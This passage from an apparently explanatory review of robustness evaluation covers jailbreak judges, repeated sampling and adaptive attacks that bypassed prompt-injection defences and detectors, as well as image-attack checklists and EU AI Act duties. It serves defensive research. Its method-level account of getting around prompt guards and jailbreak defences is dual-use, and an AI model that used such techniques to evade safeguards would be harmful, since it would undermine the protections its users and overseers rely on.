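| Harmful answers caught | 76% | 90% |
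| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge is equally accurate on both systems, but system B appears much less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and attack.

In a comparison with human labels on 859 answers, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. These rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the measured unsafe rate would then be at least 37.9%, and it was only 18.65%. The judge probably makes fewer mistakes on the benchmark's answers than on the labelled ones, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the benchmark scores.

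*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels for answers from four models under five attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Their error rate across all answers is probably lower, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that judges recognise easily. The result is still serious for attack success rates, because they count flagged answers as successes.

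Other comparisons find smaller but still considerable differences. In one of two tests in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), HarmBench's judge agreed with people on 82.0% of answers, while a judge called ShieldLM agreed on 69.4%. *JailMeter* (2026) tested eight scoring methods on the same data and found that one, StrongREJECT, recognised only 25.71% of the successful jailbreaks. Part of this disagreement comes from how success is defined, since *JailMeter* requires a complete answer, whereas HarmBench counts a clear attempt even if the instructions would not work. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack, although its experiments used only small models.

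### How much repeated attempts change the score

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. Generation Exploitation had 392 answers per request to choose from, while GCG had one. A prompt with a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is better.

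They then sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with a setting that makes answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreaks had a success rate of 88%, though with a different judge. Much of the apparent success of clever attacks may therefore come from repeated tries. Some of the requests were also not really harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

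The judge's mistakes matter more when an attack gets repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless answers. With text, unlike images, taking the worst case over several attacks also counts the judge's false alarms as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that an attack that samples up to 10,000 answers per request benefited especially from such errors. Evaluators who count the worst case therefore need people to check the successes.

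### What adaptive testing found

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed lists of old attacks or automated attacks with little computation. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defence, gave it ample computation and reached success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

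| Defence | Approach | Success rate under adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | Over 95% |
| RPO | Changes to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Training against attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training against attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
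| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Hidden check | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

These figures don't rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues found no common evaluation procedure, so they largely followed the one used in each original paper. They also tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. They say detectors can still stop unsophisticated attackers. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so the high rates are unlikely to come from a faulty judge.

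The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of defences and tasks, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the participants, since hundreds of them competed against one method. But a suite with only this search would have made almost a third of those cases look safe.

### The case for a standard suite

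The results for MELON suggest that a standard suite could still be useful. A general search that used no information about the defence broke it 76% of the time, and adding information about how the defence worked raised the success rate by only 19 percentage points. A few such searches, with a fixed amount of computation and a well-tested judge, could expose many weak defences before publication. Nasr and colleagues consider automated searches promising for this purpose but warn developers not to treat them as a target. As with AutoAttack, a defence would need to pass the suite, but passing would not be enough to show that it is robust.

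Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their pessimism. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average but see little improvement in the worst case.

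A third objection is that researchers have moved from a toy problem to real security. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating real attacks is useful even when nobody can define harm exactly. For scientific progress, however, they recommend narrower problems with formal rules, such as jailbreaks that may add only a prefix of fixed length. This would give attackers a limited space to search, much as the ε-ball does for images, but it would leave out most of what real attackers can do.

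Testing for prompt injection also avoids part of the problem, because a program can often check whether an attack worked. AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which a model uses tools such as email, can record without a judge whether the model carried out the attacker's instruction. The test still needs a strong attack, however. MetaSecAlign's developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and Nasr and colleagues raised that rate to 96% in the same environment.

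## What must a robustness claim report, and what follows when it is wrong?

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, so readers of a robustness claim need to know how hard the evaluators tried to lower it. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a checklist based on mistakes they had seen in evaluations of image classifiers. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass them all, and some of the strongest defences of the time failed at least one. Four of the checks are still worth running on almost any defence, because they take little work and a failure usually means the attack is faulty.

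### Four checks on the attack

An attack with an unlimited budget should reduce accuracy to zero, since every image then has an adversarial example. If the model still classifies 30% of the images correctly, the attack has missed their adversarial examples and may be missing others at ε = 8/255. Some results are impossible even with a limited budget. For half of all handwritten digits, a digit from another class lies within an ℓ2 distance of 9, so no model can withstand larger changes than that on most digits.

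A larger budget should never raise accuracy under attack, because the larger ball contains every image in the smaller one. If a model keeps 50% accuracy at 4/255 and 55% at 8/255, the attack at 8/255 has missed adversarial examples for at least 5% of the images, and the true accuracy at that budget is at most 50%.

Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image; if any succeeds where PGD fails, the PGD attack needs fixing.

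Doubling the number of attack iterations should change the result little. At a perturbation bound of 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, though some cases have needed a million. Few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000, so a defence that withstands only the shorter attack is of little use. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because an attack that is stuck also stops improving.

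The checklist also includes controls. The same attack should break a similar model without the defence, and it should break a randomised defence once the tester fixes the random numbers. If the attack fails in either case, its code probably has a fault.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of debugging into six automatic tests, each with a suggested repair.

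| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the program cannot compute it | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image change the loss a lot | Average over random changes, as in EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different image | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | More steps or larger ones |
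| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a substitute model but not the real one | A substitute or loss that covers the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | A different loss |

For the second indicator, the software measures the loss $L_0$ at the image and the losses $L_1, \dots, L_s$ at 100 random points very close to it:

$$V(x) = \min\left\{ \frac{1}{s} \sum_{i=1}^{s} \left| \frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0} \right|,\; 1 \right\}$$

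A value of 0.1 or more triggers the indicator. The k-Winners-Take-All network by Xiao and colleagues averaged 0.41, while an adversarially trained model averaged 0.0006, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

The fourth indicator compares the drop in loss over the last ten steps with the drop over the whole run. Suppose an attack lowers its loss from 4 to 1, and the last ten steps lower it from 1.3 to 1. Those steps account for 10% of the total drop, well above the 1% threshold, so the attack stopped too early.

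Pintor and colleagues check the first two indicators on about ten images before the main attack, since useless gradients would waste the whole run. After the attack, they check the next three, repair any fault and repeat the attack on the affected images. They check the last indicator if the attack still fails and nothing else explains why.

They tested the method on seven defences, using 100 test images for each. The table compares results from the original style of evaluation, the better of two Auto-PGD attacks (one using cross-entropy loss, the other the DLR loss), and the repaired attack.

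| Defence | Original attack | Better Auto-PGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", a detector | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a gradient-distorting layer | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, a detector | 75% | 2% | 3% |

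Two controls, an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, triggered no indicator and had 0% and 48% accuracy under attack, respectively. Auto-PGD alone exposed four of the seven defences, but only if the tester ran it with both losses. With the DLR loss alone, the "Weakness into a Strength" detector still had 68% accuracy. To expose the other three defences, the tester had to repair the particular fault in each attack.

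The seven cases don't show how common such faults are, because Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences that others had already broken. The exception is deep neural rejection, which nobody had broken before. Four of the seven people who broke it had helped to develop it.

Silent success was a fault in the libraries, because PGD returned its last image instead of its best one in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. In the original-style attack on the random transformations, this discarded a successful image in 33% of cases. AutoAttack returns the unaltered image when it finds no adversarial example. This does no harm in a direct test, but it weakens a transfer attack, because an altered image that failed on the substitute might have fooled the real model.

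Pintor and colleagues also tested six newer defences, five of them from RobustBench. All six triggered the last indicator, on between two and ten of the ten images checked, so Pintor and colleagues call the evaluations of these defences unreliable. That judgement looks too strong for the RobustBench models. One of them is the model by Carmon and colleagues, and later attacks on adversarially trained models of this kind have usually lowered their scores only slightly. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still search the small region within 8/255 well. It is a worse mistake to trust an evaluation because no indicator is triggered, and Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still succeed in that case.

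### When "AutoAttack" means a different test

The name of a standard attack guarantees little if the tester has changed the attack. In 2026, Wang added a distance-based last layer to existing robust models. The main text describes the evaluation as using "powerful AutoAttack", but the supplement describes three changes to it. Wang left out FAB because Wang considered it too weak to threaten these models, and made the other two changes because computing resources were limited.

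| Change | Effect on the score | Effect on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| No FAB | Can only raise it, probably by very little on these models | Favours any model that FAB would have broken |
| 40 steps of Auto-PGD instead of 100 | Can only raise it | Favours models that take longer to attack |
| A quarter of the CIFAR test images | Can move it either way | Makes small differences uncertain |

Wang defends the shorter attack by arguing that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early, and notes that an earlier study of the top RobustBench model also made the first two changes. The disclosed increase of about half a point over RobustBench's scores is visible in the top CIFAR-10 model, which scores 74.1% in Wang's test and 73.71% on the leaderboard.

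Wang argues that this doesn't affect comparisons, because every model was given the same test. That holds only if the shorter attack misses the same number of images on each model. The half-point estimate comes from the original models, since the new versions have no leaderboard scores. The new layer makes gradients less reliable, so a short attack may miss more images on the new versions.

The smaller sample also increases the margin of error. With 2,500 images and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin is about 1.8 points, twice that of the full test set. Using the same images for both models makes the comparison more precise, but the smallest gain on CIFAR-100, 0.4 points, amounts to only ten images. If the two models disagreed on 60 images and the new one was right on 35 of them, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The largest gain on CIFAR-10,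 5.6 points, is far too big for sampling error to explain.

Wang writes only "APGD-DLR", without saying whether the attack used the stronger, targeted form. The new layer's output depends partly on the other images in the batch, so the claim should state the batch size.

A paper that uses AutoAttack unmodified still needs to report the version, standard or "rand", and the commit, or saved state of the code, so that readers can check whether a known fault affects the score. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, which introduced DiffPure, ran both versions and reported the lower result. On randomised models, the rand version can leave accuracy higher than the standard version does, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* traces this to particular lines in one commit of the official code. *ADBM* also suggests that random outputs may disrupt the rule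 Auto-PGD uses to shorten its steps.

### A 2026 defence under the checklist

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, present a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours towards a common rhythm. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another and then learns to classify. It never trains on adversarial examples. The oscillators start from random states, so Habibi and colleagues used AutoAttack's rand version. These are their CIFAR-10 results under ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255:

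| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack, rand version, 20 gradients per step | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 starts, 5 gradients per step | 76.10% |
| PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50, transferred | 70.59% |

Much of the reporting is good. Habibi and colleagues state the norm, the budget, the AutoAttack version and the attacks it includes, and provide their training and evaluation scripts. The headline figure is an average over five separately trained models, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. The attack also works on the controls, reducing accuracy to 0.31% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and to 0.03% for a version of the new network with four-dimensional oscillators instead of two-dimensional ones.

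PGD nearly passes the iteration check, since going from 50 to 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 76.51% to 76.10%. Square Attack is weaker than the gradient-based attacks, as expected. But the transfer attack, which uses no information about the defended model, lowers accuracy over five points further than either white-box attack. The white-box attacks have therefore missed many adversarial examples.

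Habibi and colleagues disclose this result and write that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further. But their abstract gives robust accuracy as 76.63%, when their own measurements show it is at most about 70.6%. Counting an image as broken if either AutoAttack or the transfer attack succeeds would give a figure between 60% and 71%, depending on how many images both attacks break.

The claimed lead of 5.34 points is also flawed because it compares the new network with DiffPure's original 71.29%, which Lee and Kim had reduced to 46.84% in 2023. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing a new defence with the corrected results of older ones. With both figures corrected, the new network is still well ahead, but it hasn't faced years of attacks from other researchers, as DiffPure has.

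Habibi and colleagues don't say how many images they used in the AutoAttack test. The margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and about 0.8 with 10,000. They didn't vary the budget or run an unlimited attack. They also list two training runs with identical settings but robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%, and don't explain the difference.

A useful next test would be to run the standard version of AutoAttack, which includes targeted attacks and Square Attack, on the variant of the network that uses no random numbers and kept 76.81%. The standard version can test that variant properly, the run would take little compute, and the result would be comparable with RobustBench scores. The images that only the transfer attack broke would also be good starting points for an adaptive attack.

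### Documented and plausible harms

The best-documented harm is to research. *Purify++* (2023) tests a later purification defence with DiffPure's PGD settings and reports an improvement over DiffPure. By then, Lee and Kim had shown that such tests greatly overstated DiffPure's robustness. The newer defence may be better, but this comparison is weak evidence that it is.

A weak test can also change which line of research looks most promising. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that purification does better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under PGD with EOT. A reader who saw only the AutoAttack results would wrongly conclude that purification is more robust.

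Corrections take a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one re-evaluated earlier ones. Re-examining the ICLR 2018 defences took five times as long for rebuilding them as for attacking them. A failed defence doesn't discredit its whole approach. Tramèr and colleagues, who broke thirteen defences, acknowledge that some versions of the same techniques may improve robustness.

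Deploying a model that is less robust than claimed could plausibly cause harm, but these re-evaluations cover research models and don't link any real attack to an inflated score. The risk is greatest where attackers have something to gain, as with malware and spam filters. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people have a financial reason to make self-driving cars misread road signs. Pintor and colleagues re-ran a published attack on MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware. MalConv still caught 26% of the altered programs, but three indicators showed faults in the attack, so the true detection rate is probably lower. A company that relied on the 26% figure might leave out other protection.

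An auditor could also plausibly certify a model based on a faulty test. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes checks for auditors, including whether the developers carried out adversarial testing. A ten-step PGD run counts as adversarial testing, so an auditor who asked nothing more could approve a model that a better attack would break completely.

### What the EU AI Act and NIST ask for

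Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" (quoted in *COMPL-AI Framework*, 2024). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets the article as covering how a system behaves when someone tries to interfere with it, rather than theft of the model. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) points out that the article's fifth paragraph explicitly requires protection from adversarial attacks.

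*Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists related duties. Providers of high-risk systems must include information about robustness, such as metrics, and its limitations in the instructions for use. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them adversarially.

Article 15 doesn't name a norm, a budget, an attack or a minimum robust accuracy. The compliance questions in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) therefore include which numerical threshold providers consider appropriate and whether they have looked for EU-approved benchmarks. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues for standards that take a system's context into account.

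The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay leaves time to agree on tests before providers have to rely on them.

*Auto-ART* describes NIST's AI 100-2 (2025) as a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations. The taxonomy's terms can help a team state a threat model clearly, but they don't determine how many steps an attack should take or what score is good enough.

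### How to word a claim

A claim should let a stranger repeat the test and see how it might be wrong. For a randomised defence, it also has to state how many random draws the attack averaged and how many runs decided whether an image counted as broken. Here is a model wording for an imaginary deterministic defence that rounds pixel values:

> We assume a white-box attacker who knows the whole defence, wants any wrong answer and may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 (ℓ∞, pixels scaled from 0 to 1). On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy was 90.0% without an attack and 62.4% under the standard version of AutoAttack (commit a392200, default settings). An adaptive attack that used BPDA to get around the defence's rounding, with 1,000 steps and 10 random starts, lowered accuracy to 58.1%. When we counted an image as broken if either attack succeeded, accuracy was 57.6%, with a sampling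 error of about 1 point. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Doubling the steps lowered it by less than 0.1 points. Accuracy fell each time we raised the limit on pixel changes and reached 0% with no limit. Transfer attacks and Square Attack broke no further images. We have published the code, the weights and the altered images.
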